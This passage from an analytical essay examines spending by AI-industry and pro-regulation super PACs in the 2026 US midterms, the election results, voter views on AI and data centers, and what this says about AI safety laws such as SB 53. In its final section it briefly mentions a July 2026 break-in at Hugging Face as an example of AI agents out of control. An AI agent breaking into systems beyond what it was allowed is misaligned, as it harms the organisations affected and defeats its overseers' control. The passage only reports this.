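Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. The two trackers probably differ in which groups they count as AI groups and in how quickly they add late spending. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, federal records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network when Gage checked, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Earlier counts also conflicted. CNBC found that the two biggest networks alone had spent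 at least $44 million by the end of June, but in mid-July WYSU (2026) cited a lower total from the nonprofit OpenSecrets, $43.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs.

Both November totals cover only federal races, so they leave out state campaigns, lobbying and much of the issue advertising. Opponents of regulation may also have raised more money than they spent on candidates. Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First reported $80 million by the end of June 2026. Supporters of AI rules clearly have enough money to make an attack expensive, but the November totals don't establish that they now have more than their opponents.

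### The November results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First backed except Bores. Most of these candidates were likely to win anyway. Kovacevich said that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

General elections in competitive seats were a harder test, and both networks did badly when they backed Republicans. The table shows the results Gage lists, except Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

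| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz in Florida won | Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California won | Pete Ricketts in Nebraska won; Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida lost |

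Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat won despite having Leading the Future's support. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and took control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A wave that size would have beaten many of these Republicans even without any election spending over AI.

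Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they regarded as too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their general-election targets lost, but most were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is also hard to separate from the electoral wave against Republicans.

Leading the Future had already become cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

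### What voters thought

In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although no issue had risen faster in importance. Kovacevich concluded that AI was not a top priority for voters.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. This can be consistent with the earlier ranking, because someone can call an issue a major factor when asked about it directly and still place 28 others above it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about the risks that SB 53 addresses.

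Many voters were probably thinking about data centers. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them, and 40 went against the industry. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

People who oppose data centers worry mostly about electricity bills, water and land, none of which a frontier safety law regulates. Their anger still matters for AI safety laws, because it gives politicians a reason to be seen standing up to the industry. Piper uses this incentive to explain why the Fairshake method failed on AI. Most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, so politicians could give way to that industry without losing votes, whereas giving way to the AI industry can lose them votes.

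However, a politician could respond to that pressure by opposing a data center and doing nothing about dangerous models. Public opinion has made it riskier to side openly with AI companies, but it hasn't produced a clear demand for any particular safety rule.

### What the elections can test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may also have weakened the industry's position by November, by giving voters and politicians a concrete example of AI agents out of control. But it came too late to explain the first signs of retreat. OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future on June 1, and within days of the June primary Politico reported that the group was reluctant to repeat the Bores campaign. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, the growing anger at data centers and the size of Public First's response are more plausible explanations for those early signs.

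The elections can't show whether SB 53 raised or lowered opposition, because too many other factors influenced them. Many of the advertisements weren't about AI, which makes the effect even harder to infer. In Texas, Leading the Future promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so votes for or against him are almost no evidence of voters' views on AI laws.

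The group's choice of races is slightly better evidence of whether modest laws provoke opposition. If adopted laws had provoked the group, it should have concentrated on opposing the people responsible for them. Instead, its largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which had no frontier safety law, and its largest primary campaign concerned a bill that Hochul had not yet signed when the group chose its target. But a U.S. senator from any state can vote to override California's SB 53, so the South Carolina spending might still have been an indirect response to that law.

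The elections are evidence against the simpler claim that sponsoring an AI safety law ruins a political career. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, is going to Congress, and Fiefia is going to the Utah Senate. Bores lost by a few points to a man who had sponsored the same law. These are only a few politicians, and Wiener and Bores both ran in heavily Democratic districts, so their results are weak evidence of how a sponsor would do in a swing seat.

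Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it is committed to several election cycles. The group accepted the RAISE Act once Hochul had weakened the bill. The bills now before Congress would let the government block a model's release, and the group's response to them will be better evidence of whether it has come to accept oversight than its 2026 spending was.
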